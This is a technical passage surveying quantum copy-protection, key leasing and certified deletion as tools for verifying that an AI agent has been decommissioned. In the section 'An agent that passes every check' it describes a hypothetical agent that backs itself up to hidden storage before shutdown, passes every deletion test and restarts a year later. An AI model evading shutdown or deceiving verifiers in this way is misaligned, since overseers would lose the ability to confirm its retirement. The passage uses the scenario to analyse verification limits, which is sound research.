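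Preparing each program with fresh random choices avoids this problem. In 2024 Çakan and Goyal proved, using a classical oracle, that a pirate who collects any number of these programs cannot make an extra one. *More is Less* (Hao, Li and colleagues, September 2026) showed that identical copies can also be safe if the maker chooses the program state at random from all possible n-qubit states. To make an extra program, a pirate must either learn the function or clone the state. Cloning takes about 2^(n/2) queries, or 2¹²⁸ for 256 qubits, and starting with more copies hardly reduces this until their number approaches 2ⁿ.

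Hao and colleagues' theorem applies to functions such as signing and decryption, whose outputs a verifier can check without using the function itself. It also requires a quantum oracle that recognises the random state and runs the program. Hao and colleagues suggest that states defined by an ordinary function might eventually replace the random ones, but they leave open how to build such a scheme and prove it secure.

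## Secure leasing as a way to give back the ability to run a program

Copy-protection prevents a holder from turning one working program into two, but he can keep the one he has forever. *Secure leasing* lets a lender check that he has given it up. The lender encodes a program or a key as a quantum state and sends it to a borrower, who can use it as often as he likes. When the lease ends, the borrower either returns the state or destroys it in a way that produces a certificate. If the lender accepts the state or certificate, the borrower can no longer do what the program or key allowed him to do. The lender is both the maker and the verifier in the earlier terminology, and the borrower is the holder.

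Leasing comes closer to decommissioning an agent than any other tool in unclonable cryptography. Certified deletion protects a message only if the holder has never had the key, whereas a borrower has full use of the program before returning it. Leasing is also easier to achieve than copy-protection, because a leasing scheme may allow the borrower to make a second working program, as long as the borrower cannot keep one and still satisfy the lender.

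### Software leasing and its weak guarantee

Ananth and La Placa introduced secure software leasing in 2020. Their definition has four procedures. *Gen* produces the lender's secret key, and *Lessor* uses it to turn a program into a quantum state. *Run* lets the borrower compute the program's output on any input. *Check* uses the secret key to test a state that the borrower returns.

In the security game for a fixed-term lease, the borrower turns the state into two systems, which may be entangled, and gives the first to the lender. The borrower wins if the first system passes Check and the second still computes the program when he feeds it to Run. In an open-ended lease, the borrower returns nothing and wins by producing two states that both work with Run.

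This guarantee is weak because it covers only pirates who use the official Run procedure. Ananth and La Placa had in mind cases like a subscriber to Microsoft's Xbox library who copies the games before cancelling. If the copies fail on every Xbox, few people will want them, even if they work on some other machine.

Their own scheme provides only the weak guarantee. The borrower receives a subspace state, programs that test membership in the subspace and its complement, an obfuscated version of the leased program, and a proof that the lender prepared all of this correctly. Run verifies the proof and the state before it executes the obfuscated program. After returning the subspace state, the borrower cannot pass these checks again, because he would have to clone the state or forge a proof for a different one. But, as with copy detection, he can copy the obfuscated program at the start and run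 it without the checks. The verifier of an agent therefore needs the strong guarantee, under which whatever the borrower has kept fails however he runs it.

The early schemes also covered few programs. Most dealt with *compute-and-compare* programs, which calculate a result and accept only if it equals a secret value. A password checker is the simplest example. Ananth and La Placa's proof needed tools based on iO, and even weak leasing is impossible for the contrived unlearnable programs that cannot be copy-protected. *Quantum copy-protection of compute-and-compare programs in the quantum random oracle model* (2020) adapted one construction to both copy-protection and leasing, using an idealised hash function. *Secure Software Leasing Without Assumptions* (2021) needed no computational assumption. Its proof uses a form of copy-protection in which one of the two people running the program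 is honest, which suits leasing because the lender tests the returned state honestly.

### Lending a decryption key, step by step

*Secure key leasing* provides the strong guarantee for cryptographic keys. Someone who lends out an ordinary decryption key can end the loan only by switching to a new key and announcing the new public key to everyone. Anyone who misses the announcement will keep sending messages that the former borrower can read. *A Simple Framework for Secure Key Leasing* (Kitagawa, Morimae and Yamakawa, 2024) describes a scheme that lets the lender keep her public key.

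1. For each of n positions, the lender generates two ordinary secret keys with matching public keys. She publishes all 2n public keys.
2. She picks a random bit and a random basis for each position, as for a BB84 state. A computational position holds its bit together with the one secret key that the bit selects. A Hadamard position holds both secret keys in superposition, and its bit determines the sign between them. She sends the resulting state to the borrower.
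3. To send an n-bit message, anyone can encrypt each bit twice, under the two public keys for its position.
4. The borrower decrypts without measuring which secret key he is using. Both keys give the same bit, so reading that bit does not disturb the state.
5. To delete the key, he measures everything in the Hadamard basis and sends the results to the lender as a certificate.
6. The lender checks the results at the Hadamard positions and ignores the rest.

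For example, suppose that the secret keys at one Hadamard position are 01 and 11, and that its random bit is 0. (Real keys are much longer.) The borrower then holds

(|0, 01⟩ + |1, 11⟩)/√2.

A Hadamard measurement gives one bit *e* for the first qubit and two bits *d* for the key. The keys differ only in their first bit, and as a result *e* always equals the first bit of *d*. In general, if the keys are k₀ and k₁ and the random bit is *x*, the results satisfy

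e = x ⊕ d·(k₀ ⊕ k₁).

The lender knows both keys and the random bit, so she can check this equation.

A dishonest borrower can instead measure the position in the computational basis. He might get 1 and 11, an ordinary secret key that he can copy. But the measurement destroys the superposition, so any certificate he invents for this position satisfies the equation only half the time. Since he does not know which positions the lender will check, he can steal one key undetected with probability 3/4. If he steals the keys at 256 positions, he goes undetected with probability (3/4)²⁵⁶, about 1 in 10³².

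A thief who takes only one key therefore usually passes, but he can read only one bit of each message. So in the basic security game, the lender encrypts a random n-bit message after accepting the certificate, and the borrower wins only if he recovers all of it. A standard technique then uses this security to protect a single bit, which the sender masks with the XOR of a random selection of the message bits.

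The borrower loses only his future access. He still knows every message he decrypted during the lease, and if he borrowed a signing key, the signatures he made remain valid.

### Why a borrower cannot both delete and decrypt

The proof relies on the same property of BB84 states as certified deletion: nobody who reports the Hadamard bits correctly can also learn all the computational bits. Suppose a borrower could pass the check and still decrypt. Kitagawa and colleagues imagine giving him a doctored ciphertext that, at each computational position, encrypts one bit under the first public key and the opposite bit under the second. He has only one of the two secret keys there, so he cannot tell that the bits differ. But the bit he decrypts depends on which key he has, so it reveals the hidden computational bit. His certificate and the bits he decrypts would together give the Hadamard bits and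 the computational bits, which is impossible.

The same kind of ciphertext can harm an honest borrower. A stranger can encrypt 0 under one public key and 1 under the other at a Hadamard position. When the borrower reads the decrypted bit, he learns which key he used, and the superposition collapses. He can still decrypt, but his certificate will be wrong at that position half the time. A stranger who does this at every position can make it practically impossible for the borrower to prove that he deleted the key.

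*Trapdoor Functions with Secure Key Leasing and Copy Protection* points out that earlier leased and copy-protected decryption keys can generally become unusable after decrypting certain ciphertexts, and it constructs the first keys that remain usable after decrypting any ciphertext. The leasing construction needs only ordinary public-key encryption and a special kind of pseudorandom generator. The paper also shows how to lease a trapdoor, the secret that lets its owner reverse a function, assuming that learning with errors is hard. A leased agent that handles messages from strangers would need similar protection, because otherwise one hostile message could leave it unable to prove its deletion.

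### Lenders without quantum equipment, and groups of borrowers

In the scheme above, the lender has to prepare a quantum state and send it. *A Unified Approach to Quantum Key Leasing with a Classical Lessor* (Kitagawa, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows how a lender with an ordinary computer can lease decryption keys, pseudorandom functions and signing keys over an ordinary connection, while the borrower builds the quantum state.

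The lender sends the borrower a set of functions and keeps their trapdoors. Half of them, chosen at random, are two-to-one, like the functions in the semi-quantum scheme for certified deletion. The rest are one-to-one, and the borrower cannot tell which are which. He evaluates each function as in that scheme and reports the output, which leaves him with a superposition of the two matching inputs for each two-to-one function. The two-to-one functions replace the Hadamard positions, and the one-to-one functions replace the computational ones.

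He now needs a working key in each half of the superposition. He gets them through *secure function evaluation*, a protocol in which he sends an encrypted input and learns the output of the lender's program on that input, but nothing else about the program. He runs his side in superposition. The encryption hides his input so completely that he can measure the encrypted message and send it without revealing which half he is in. The lender's program outputs a secret key with the input embedded in it as a watermark, so each half gets a working key marked with its own input.

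To delete the key, the borrower reverses the last computation and measures what remains in the Hadamard basis. If he could still decrypt after passing the check, the lender could extract the watermarks from whatever program he was using. He would then have produced both correct Hadamard results for the two-input functions and valid inputs for all the one-input functions, which is infeasible if learning with errors is hard. The protocol takes a fixed number of rounds, and for decryption keys, the borrower can create the key without back-and-forth with the lender.

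Both schemes are designed for a borrower who has one key. But a broadcaster might lend keys to thousands of customers and refund anyone who returns a key during a trial period. A group of customers could then pool their keys, return all of them, and try to keep something that works. *Collusion-Resistant Quantum Secure Key Leasing Beyond Decryption* (Kitagawa, Nishimaki and Pappu, 2025) extended protection against such groups from decryption keys to pseudorandom functions and signatures.

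The construction for pseudorandom functions uses *traitor tracing*, which gives each user a slightly different key so that a pirate program always reveals at least one of the keys used to make it. Each leased key is a superposition of two traceable keys. If a group kept a working program, one of the superposed keys could be extracted from it. But a group that can supply such a key cannot reliably produce valid certificates for all the leased states. The guarantee applies only if the group returns every key, so a company that ran thousands of leased agents would likewise have to account for all of them.

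The table shows what each kind of leasing assumes.

| Leased key | Lender sends a quantum state | Lender has an ordinary computer | Groups of borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decryption key | Any secure public-key encryption | Learning with errors | Learning with errors, any number of keys |
| Pseudorandom function | One-way functions | Learning with errors | Learning with errors, maximum number set in advance |
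| Signing key | Short integer solution | Learning with errors | Short integer solution, any number of keys |

None of these results needs indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), but all current plain-model copy-protection schemes for such keys do. These schemes rely on iO partly because copy-protected decryption and signing keys could serve as publicly checkable quantum money, which nobody knows how to build from standard assumptions. Leasing avoids this obstacle because it needs only a lender with a secret record.

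### Deleting a whole program

*Software with Certified Deletion* (Bartusek, Goyal and colleagues) extends the strong guarantee beyond keys, but its construction needs indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). The lender masks the program's code with the secret shift of a coset state, then gives the borrower the coset state and an obfuscated program containing the masked code. To run the program, the borrower feeds in the coset state and an input. The obfuscated program computes the shift from any string in the shifted subspace, unmasks the code, runs it on the input and outputs only the answer. All the strings in the superposition give the same answer, so running the program leaves the state intact. To delete the program, the borrower measures the coset state in the Hadamard basis, which destroys the shift and yields a string that serves as the certificate.

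The obfuscated program must reject strings that the borrower has tampered with, or he could use altered strings to learn about the code. But if the program contained the exact shift to recognise valid strings, someone who broke the obfuscation years later could recover the code. Bartusek and colleagues therefore make the program test membership in a larger shifted subspace that contains the correct one. With 512 qubits, a random string passes this test with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, so false strings that pass are very hard to find. The larger subspace also contains 2¹²⁸ different shifts of the smaller one, so breaking the obfuscation after deletion does not reveal which shift was correct.

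The security game uses two programs that differ on only one input, which is hard to find even for someone who has the code of both. The borrower receives one of the programs and deletes it, and then the lender tells him the input. He still cannot tell which program he had. If he had kept a way to run it, he could have tried that input and identified the program from its output.

The game does not cover inputs that are easy to find. The borrower may have run the program on those before deleting it, and nobody can check what he remembers. This is a large gap for most software and a larger one for an agent. The theorem could cover an agent's response to a secret passphrase, but not its responses to ordinary requests, which make a hidden copy useful.

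Bartusek and colleagues also give an interactive version in which the encrypted program runs on the borrower's computer. The lender has to help with every run, so she can count them. This version assumes only that learning with errors is hard. It also protects the lender (the client) if the borrower (the server) cheats during the computation, which Bartusek and Khurana's protocol did not. In that protocol, a dishonest server could send the client a superposition of an encrypted secret bit and an encrypted 0. The client's reading collapsed the superposition only if the secret bit was 1, so the server could learn the bit by checking for a collapse when the client sent the state back. In the new protocol, the client uses her key only after verifying a proof that the server computed honestly.

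### Who can check what came back

Condition (a) required the holder to surrender the running agent, not a decoy. In a lease of the kind described above, a borrower who measures a decoy state has to guess at every Hadamard position, so his certificate is almost certainly wrong. The lender can detect the decoy only because she made the original state and recorded how, just as Wiesner's bank identifies its notes from its ledger.

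Even so, a valid certificate shows only that the borrower gave up the use of the program he was lent. He could have left the leased quantum state untouched for the whole lease and run a different program. This doesn't matter to a lender who only wants her own program back, but it does matter to the other party to a merger, who wants to know that the particular agent she negotiated with is gone.

When an agent "returns" itself, the agent or the company that runs it is both maker and holder of the state, and the verifier has no record to compare the certificate with. If the agent supplies the checking key, it can prepare a decoy with a matching key and produce a valid certificate for the decoy. Bartusek and colleagues show how to let anyone verify a certificate, assuming iO, but the public checking program still comes from whoever prepared the state. The agent may also have kept the instructions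 for making the state, and no certificate can rule that out.

A lease would work better if a third party prepared the agent's state before the agent started work and kept the checking key. When the agent retired, its operator would send the certificate to this lender, who could then give the other side the checking key to repeat the check. In the 2024 scheme of Kitagawa and colleagues, the checking key is safe to reveal at that point because it contains secret keys only for the Hadamard positions. *Public Key Encryption with Secure Key Leasing* (2023) used an earlier scheme that put every position in superposition, so its checking key contained all the secret keys, and revealing it would have restored the borrower's access.

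The other side would still have to trust that the lender had lent the real agent and kept no means of making another. They could avoid relying on a third party by acting as the lender themselves, and the protocol for lenders with ordinary computers would let them do so remotely. But they would then have to supply the secrets being lent, and that protocol leases cryptographic keys, not whole agents.

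## The maker of a quantum state can make it again

A lender can check a returned quantum key because she recorded how she made it, and she could use the same record to make the key again. Her ability to do so is harmless when she is the party that needs protection. But an agent that encodes itself as a quantum state also has the record of how it made that state, so it can surrender the state and make another copy.

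### The objection step by step

The objection has four premises.

1. The security proofs protect an honest maker from a dishonest holder. Ananth and La Placa call their guarantee "lessor security" and define it against a malicious borrower. Bartusek and Khurana prove that a commitment with certified deletion keeps its secret from a corrupt receiver, but the sender in that proof follows the protocol.
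2. The maker has a recipe, and the recipe is ordinary data. In the definition of copy-protection that Aaronson and colleagues use, the maker runs an efficient procedure on a secret key and the function *f* to produce the program state. She can run it as often as she likes. For a subspace state of 256 qubits, the secret is a list of 128 strings that generate the subspace, which fits in 4 kilobytes.
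3. An agent that encodes itself is both maker and holder. In terms of the locked safe that Broadbent and Islam describe, it has had the safe and the key at the same time, so returning the safe proves nothing.
4. Nobody can prove that they deleted ordinary data.

The agent therefore cannot prove it has lost the ability to prepare its state again. Some quantum states are hard to duplicate, even for their maker, but using one would not erase the code that the agent started with. The agent existed as ordinary data before it was a quantum state, and any backup from that time will run on an ordinary computer, with no need for the recipe.

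### An agent that passes every check

Suppose an agent, A, agrees to shut down in favour of a successor that it has designed together with another agent, B.

1. Before the negotiations start, A copies its code and memory to rented storage, with a small program that will start the copy in a year.
2. A encodes itself as a copy-protected program, made of a 256-qubit subspace state and some obfuscated code, and hands it to B.
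3. B runs the program on 1,000 questions and gets the answers that A would have given.
4. B destroys the quantum state and is satisfied that A is gone.
5. A year later, the copy starts.

B's checks worked. She received the real agent, as condition (a) requires, and nobody had made a second working state from it, as condition (b) requires. But condition (c), that no recipe or earlier ordinary copy survives, failed. A better test of the quantum state could not have prevented this, because the rented storage played no part in the procedure and B saw exactly what an honest agent would have shown her.

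This can happen even if A is honest. The company that trained A may have kept intermediate versions, or a data centre may have made routine backups that A never knew about.

### Letting somebody else prepare the state

A trusted third party, such as a notary, could prepare the state instead. A sends its code to the notary, who encodes it, returns the quantum state and keeps the checking key. A never learns the secret subspace, so it cannot prepare the state again. But A had the code before sending it and could have copied it then. The notary could rule out earlier copies only if it had built A from the start or controlled every machine A had ever run on.

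Both sides must also trust the notary to erase the code and the recipe, because nobody can verify the erasure. A notary may still be safer to trust than the agent, since it gains nothing from running the agent later and can let inspectors into its building. Dividing the secret between two notaries helps only if they never combine their parts. *Enhanced Security of Public Key Encryption with Certified Deletion* (2025) notes the same weakness in a scheme for secret sharing with certified deletion, whose guarantee fails if the two parties collude.

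The verifier could avoid trusting a notary by preparing the state herself, and she would not need to send qubits. In *Quantum cryptography with classical communication*, Gheorghiu, Metger and Poremba (2022) showed how a vendor with an ordinary computer can make an untrusted recipient's quantum computer prepare BB84 states. Only the vendor knows which states they are, assuming that learning with errors is hard.

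This works well for a random key, which the verifier can invent, but badly for an agent, because she can only encode a program that she has. A would have to give B its code, and B could then keep the hidden copy. A's own backups would also be unaffected.

### Preparing the state jointly

Two parties can prepare a quantum state that neither of them can describe. Take the states

|+_θ⟩ = (|0⟩ + e^{iθ}|1⟩)/√2,

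where θ is an angle. A sends a server the state with a secret angle α, and B sends one with a secret angle β. The server flips B's qubit if A's qubit is |1⟩, without measuring A's qubit, and then measures B's qubit in the computational basis. If the result is 0, the remaining qubit has angle α + β. If the result is 1, it has angle α − β. Each party knows only one of the two angles, so if both chose at random, neither knows the final state.

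With the angles 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, this gives four states in two incompatible bases, which are as useful as BB84 states. *Asymmetric Quantum Secure Multi-Party Computation With Weak Clients Against Dishonest Majority* (Kapourniotis, Kashefi and colleagues, 2023) uses jointly prepared states of this kind to run whole quantum computations on a server. The protocol is secure even if all but one of the clients collude with the server. It handles the secret angles through ordinary *secure multi-party computation*, so no single party has to handle them. In such a computation, several parties calculate something from their private data without showing the data to each other.

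Their full protocol takes and returns only ordinary data, so it could not deliver an agent as a quantum state. *Verification of Quantum Computations without Trusted Preparations or Measurements* (2024) extends joint preparation to a wider class of quantum operations. *Secure Multi-party Quantum Computation with a Dishonest Majority* (Dulek, Grilo and colleagues, 2019) allows quantum inputs and outputs. In its protocol, the players add "trap" qubits in the state |0⟩ to each data qubit, and every player in turn applies a secret random Clifford operation to the group. Only the secure ordinary computation can work out the combined operation. To test for tampering, the player who has the qubits performs an operation supplied by that computation, which disguises some of the traps, and then measures those traps. Someone who has tampered with the qubits must guess a long random string to pass the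 test.

*Secure Multi-party Quantum Computation* (Crépeau, Gottesman and Smith, 2002) gives a protocol that needs no computational assumptions but tolerates cheating only by fewer than one sixth of the players. Later work raised the limit to just under half. When two agents merge, either might cheat, and one cheater out of two exceeds both limits. The protocol of Dulek and colleagues tolerates any number of cheaters as long as one player is honest, but it assumes a secure ordinary computation, whose setup phase typically needs computational assumptions. An agent that recorded the setup messages and broke them years later might recover the recipe. Either side can also abort the protocol, so neither should give up its resources before the protocol ends.

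Joint preparation hides the recipe for the quantum state, but A still has to supply its own code as an input. Dulek and colleagues' protocol guarantees a correct calculation on whatever inputs the dishonest players choose. A could therefore enter a decoy's code, or enter its real code and keep a copy.

### An agent that never existed as ordinary data

To rule out earlier copies, the parties could create the agent inside the protocol. Each party would enter a secret random string. The protocol would combine the strings into a seed, use the seed to build the agent in encrypted form, and release only a copy-protected quantum state. If at least one party chose its string at random and kept it secret, nobody would know the seed or ever have had the agent's code, so nobody could have backed it up.

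This is the only one of the four proposals that could satisfy condition (c), but it needs a great deal to go right.

- The whole construction of the agent has to take place inside the secure computation. For an agent based on machine learning, this includes its training. In the protocol of Dulek and colleagues, the number of rounds of quantum communication grows with the number of players multiplied by the depth of the calculation, meaning the number of steps that must happen one after another.
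- The random seed has to make a real difference. If anyone could repeat the public part of the procedure with a new seed and get an agent with the same goals and abilities, they would not need the original code.
- Somebody has to be able to copy-protect the finished agent, and no existing scheme is known to do this for agents.
- The verifier must have taken part in creating the agent, or trust somebody who did. If all the participants were allies, they could have pooled their secrets and recovered the code.

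The last requirement is a particular problem for Dai's merger, because two agents meeting for the first time were not present at each other's creation and cannot redo it jointly. The method could help a group of companies or governments that wanted to build a new agent and later prove to one another that they had retired it.

### When nobody trusts the equipment

Even an honest maker may have bad equipment. A device that should emit one photon in a secret state might emit two and send the extra one to the holder. *Device-independent* protocols protect against this by testing how the equipment behaves, regardless of who built it.

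The usual test is the CHSH game, named after the physicists Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt. Alice, the maker, and Bob, the holder, each have a device that receives a random bit as a question and answers with a bit. The devices win if their answers differ when both questions are 1 and agree otherwise. Devices that cannot communicate win at most 75% of the time if they are classical, and at most about 85.4% if they share entangled qubits. Apart from irrelevant differences, only one combination of state and measurements reaches the quantum maximum. This property, called *rigidity*, lets Alice infer from the score which state the devices share and how they measure it.

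*Flexible rigidity* (Arqand, Kundu and Tan, 2026) turns this into a general method for replacing trusted preparation. Alice and Bob use their devices for many rounds, one after another. Alice chooses at random which rounds are tests and scores the game in those rounds. In the other rounds, her device measures its half of an entangled pair, which leaves Bob's half in a BB84 state that she knows and he does not. If the score is high enough, she continues as though she had prepared those states with trusted equipment.

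The difficulty was noise. If each of a million entangled pairs is slightly imperfect, the whole collection is easy to distinguish from a million perfect pairs, even though each pair is nearly right. Earlier rigidity proofs measured this overall difference, so they required the noise to shrink as the number of pairs grew. Arqand and colleagues instead limit how much more likely a successful attack can become when real devices replace ideal ones. For *m* usable states, they show that

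probability of passing the test and cheating ≤ √(2^{km} × ideal probability of cheating),

where *k* is a small number that depends on how strict the test is. For Broadbent and Lord's unclonable encryption, the ideal probability is at most 0.854ᵐ. With m = 1,000 and k = 0.1, the bound is about 2⁻⁶⁴, leaving out the extra information that Alice would send to correct errors.

The permitted noise no longer shrinks as *m* grows, but it is still tiny. By a rough calculation from Arqand and colleagues' formula for the CHSH game, the devices would have to score within 10⁻²⁰ of the maximum. They call a constant in this formula loose, so better proofs may allow far more noise.

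They apply the method to three tasks:

- *Unclonable encryption.* For messages of any length, two readers cannot both recover a whole random message. For one-bit messages, they also achieve the stronger guarantee, unclonable indistinguishability.
- *Copy-protection of multi-bit point functions.* Such a function returns a secret string *v* if the input is a particular password *y*, and a string of zeros otherwise.
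- *Blind randomness expansion.* Alice uses an untrusted device to generate random bits that stay secret from Bob, who supplied it.

The copy-protection scheme uses the password as an encryption key and *v* as the message. Alice also publishes a short hash of the password, so Bob's program can detect most wrong inputs without using the qubits. In the security game, each of the two cheats separately receives the password half the time and a random wrong input otherwise. Arqand and colleagues warn that security would probably fail in a stronger game with adaptively chosen inputs. The result does not cover signing keys, pseudorandom functions or general programs, let alone an agent.

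The proof also assumes that the two devices are shielded from each other during every round, because a hidden transmitter in Alice's device could reveal everything. Gheorghiu and colleagues' method, which had already been used for point functions, needs only one quantum device, but it relies on learning with errors and tolerates less noise as the protocol grows. For certified deletion, *Composably secure device-independent encryption with certified deletion* describes a similar test in which Alice sends questions to Bob's devices and accepts the deletion if nearly all the answers match her records.

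In all these protocols, Alice is honest and keeps the secret records. The protocols remove the need to trust the equipment, but they do not prevent a maker from using her records to prepare the state again.

### Encrypted clones

A holder without the recipe might still try to copy the state itself. The no-cloning theorem rules out usable copies, but *Encrypted Qubits can be Cloned* (Yamaguchi and Kempf, 2025) shows that the holder can make any number of perfect copies if they are encrypted with a key that works only once.

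To make *n* encrypted clones of a qubit, the holder prepares *n* pairs of entangled qubits, each with a signal qubit and a noise qubit. He then applies the same Pauli operator to the original and every signal qubit, in an equal superposition of the four possibilities I, X, Y and Z. Each signal qubit becomes an encrypted clone that looks completely random on its own. The noise qubits, which this operation doesn't touch, together form the key.

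The holder can turn any one clone back into the original state, but this uses up the key, which is the full set of noise qubits. The other clones and the noise qubits then contain no information about the original. He can reverse the decryption and choose a different clone, but he then loses the state he had recovered.

In *Experimental demonstration that qubits can be cloned at will*, Yamaguchi, Rullkötter and colleagues (2026) showed that the method also works on real hardware, using IBM quantum processors with up to 154 qubits. They made as many as 77 encrypted clones of one qubit and still recovered a signal above noise. With up to 27 clones, the recovered qubit was demonstrably still entangled with a partner qubit, as the original had been.

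Suppose a holder makes 100 encrypted clones of every qubit in a ciphertext and then has to prove deletion. He needs the correct Hadamard results for the trap qubits but does not know which qubits are traps. If he decrypts one clone of each qubit and measures it, he gets a valid certificate, but the other 99 clones become useless. Reversing the decryption after the measurement would only encrypt the measured state again. If he leaves the clones encrypted, he has to guess the trap results.

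A holder who uses only part of the key might still learn something useful, because cheating requires only the computational-basis bits, not the whole state. In *Encrypted clones can leak*, Gianini, Hasan and colleagues (2026) found that some sets of encrypted clones reveal partial information about the original even though they are not enough to recover it, depending on whether certain numbers of qubits are odd or even. But Bartusek and Khurana's proof covers any quantum operation the holder performs before he sends the certificate, including encrypted cloning with any part of the key. Encrypted clones therefore do not defeat a deletion check whose maker is honest.

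They do make it harder to prove deletion by searching the holder's hardware. Destroying 99 of 100 clones achieves nothing if the holder still has the last one and the key. He can even replace a lost noise qubit with the signal qubit from the same pair, as long as he has at least one complete pair. But if the searcher destroys both qubits of any one pair, the remaining pairs cannot restore the state. She must also destroy the original qubit, which the cloning operation altered but did not erase. Otherwise, the holder could measure any intact pair to learn which Pauli operator to undo on the original qubit, and so recover the state.

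## What an agent's behaviour reveals, and what counts as a copy of it

An encrypted clone does nothing until its holder decrypts it, but an agent has to work, and its behaviour depends on its internal state. Somebody who cannot copy the agent's quantum state might still learn enough by watching the agent to rebuild that state, or to build another program that does the same job. Condition (d) was that nobody has built such a program, and neither a deletion certificate nor a returned key can prove that nobody has.

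### Copying a quantum mind gradually

Gidney (2016), in *Gradually Copying a Quantum Brain*, challenged the popular claim about teleportation that if a person's identity depends on quantum information, the no-cloning theorem prevents that person from being duplicated. He objected that brains have to interact with the world. A quantum detail that never affects a measurement never affects behaviour, so it can hardly be what makes somebody who they are. If a detail does affect a measurement, the result carries a trace of it. He proposed a copying procedure with four steps.

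1. Scan the brain and move the *n* qubits that define its identity into a quantum computer.
2. On an ordinary computer, keep a *density matrix*, a table of 2ⁿ × 2ⁿ numbers that records what the copier knows about those qubits. The table starts in the "maximally mixed" state, which stands for complete ignorance. Whenever the quantum computer performs an operation on the qubits, apply the same operation to the table. Whenever it measures one, update the table to fit the result.
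3. Let the simulated brain go about its life, and wait. The measurements bring the table and the true state closer together, and the copier can calculate an upper limit on the remaining difference.
4. Once the difference is small enough, use the table as a blueprint and prepare as many copies as desired.

The no-cloning theorem allows this because the copier waits until the state is known and then prepares it again, so he never duplicates an unknown state. The copies match the brain as it is at the end of the process, not as it was at the start. For a verifier, the blueprint is a recipe of the kind condition (c) rules out, and the copier obtained it without the maker's help.

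Gidney's follow-up, *Eve's Quantum Clone Computer* (2016), works through small cases in which Alice stores her qubits on Eve's quantum computer. Alice has to tell Eve which operations to perform, and Eve sees every measurement result. A company that rents quantum hardware to an agent would be in Eve's position.

If Alice stores a single qubit, the result of her first measurement reveals its state to Eve. If the result is 0, Eve knows that the qubit is now |0⟩ and can prepare another.

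With two qubits, Alice can keep her secret in the first and never measure it directly. She has Eve repeatedly flip the second qubit if the first is |1⟩, rotate the second to make its result less reliable, measure it and reset it. With the 75-degree rotation that Gidney simulated, each result matches the first qubit's bit value about 63% of the time, so it shifts the odds in Eve's table by a factor of about 1.7 towards 0 or 1. On average, it takes about 54 measurements for one value to get 14 results ahead, at which point the odds exceed 1,600 to 1. By then the first qubit is very close to |0⟩ or |1⟩, because the measurements that inform Eve also push it towards one of those states.

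Gidney also simulated a four-qubit case in which Alice kept generating random bits to confuse Eve. Eve still ended up with a fairly good copy, because each measurement that creates a random bit also reveals it to her.

### What stops the copier

The first of Gidney's two main countermeasures is to use a large state. Eve's work for each operation grows as 4ⁿ for n qubits, and at 40 qubits her table has about 10²⁴ entries. A large state is not automatically safe, though, because Eve might split the qubits into independent groups and track each separately. Gidney suspected that the general problem is very hard but could not prove it.

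The second countermeasure is to keep taking in entanglement from outside. Suppose brains exchange a few thousand entangled pairs whenever they meet, and later confirm each other's identity by asking what result a particular qubit will give if measured in a particular direction. Eve cannot duplicate her half of such a pair, because the distant half cannot be fully entangled with two qubits at once. Entanglement present at the start only delays her, but if new pairs keep arriving, her table will keep changing.

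Some details may also not have affected any measurement yet. If Alice rotates the second qubit until its results are completely random, Eve learns nothing about the first. Eve could ignore a detail that will never be used, but she cannot in general work out whether Alice's program will use it later.

Gidney concluded that quantum information alone does not make a mind impossible to copy. Its protection depends on the copier's limited computing power.

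That conclusion leaves out how long the copier has to wait. Physicists have studied nearly the same process under the name *purification*. They start with a row of qubits in the maximally mixed state, which the lecture notes *Introduction to random unitary circuits and the measurement-induced entanglement phase transition* (2023) compare to having no idea what the state is. They then alternate between applying random operations, which spread information across the row, and measuring some of the qubits. They calculate how fast the uncertainty falls.

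*Dynamical purification phase transitions induced by quantum measurements* (2019) found a sharp threshold in how often the qubits are measured. Above it, the state becomes known at a steady rate, regardless of the number of qubits. Below it, the time needed grows exponentially with that number, because the random operations hide information faster than the measurements expose it. *An introduction to monitored quantum systems and quantum trajectories* (2025) adds that, under a certain assumption, the state eventually becomes known at any measurement rate above zero, so Gidney was right about the very long run.

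More computing power does not remove this delay. *Learnability transitions in monitored quantum dynamics via eavesdropper's classical shadows* (2023) considers an eavesdropper who sees only the measurement results but knows every operation and has unlimited ordinary computing power. She wants to learn about the initial state, whereas Gidney's Eve wants the current one. Below the same kind of threshold, where measurements are rare, she needs many more runs. A quantum agent that does a lot of internal processing for each word it outputs might therefore be safe from Gidney's copier for longer than he suggested. But an agent is not a random circuit, and it is unclear which side of the threshold it would fall on.

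### From watching a state to learning a function

In the two-oracle scheme for copy-protecting programs, the holder gets the same answer f(x) whichever secret subspace the maker chose, so he learns nothing about the subspace even from a million answers. If obfuscated code replaces the oracles, he could in principle find the subspace by applying Gidney's method to the code, but for 256 qubits the method's table would have 2⁵¹² entries. Gidney's conclusion also applies here, because copy-protection always needs a computational assumption.

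In 2018 Aaronson showed that a fairly small number of copies of a quantum state is enough to predict the results of an enormous list of measurements, a task called *shadow tomography*. If the state is a program and the list has one measurement for each possible input, the predictions amount to an ordinary description of everything the program does. But the time needed grows with the length of the list, and a program with 128-bit inputs has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs. In *Unclonable Cryptography with Unbounded Collusions and Impossibility of Hyperefficient Shadow Tomography*, Çakan and Goyal (2023) proved that no method can be fast for every program, because such a method would break their copy-protected keys. Their proof assumes strong forms of indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) and of the hardness of learning with errors.

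The pirate can therefore be denied the state, but he can always collect inputs and outputs, which are all he needs if the function is learnable. The question for an agent is how much of it someone could reconstruct from its answers.

### Rebuilding an agent from its answers

AI companies already have a good deal of evidence on this, because competitors use *distillation* on their models, in which a developer sends questions to a strong "teacher" model and trains a "student" model on the answers. Developers also often distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

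In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling its Claude models without authorisation, using more than 16 million exchanges generated through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. This averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which an ordinary heavy user could easily produce. The NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations against six companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026), and said that distillation was the core of their development strategy.

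These claims come from an injured party and its government. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that no public technical records verify the more recent allegations about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and that similar outputs do not prove that one model learned from another. A verifier looking for imitations of a retired agent would have the same difficulty, because she could not tell where a suspicious program came from by its answers alone.

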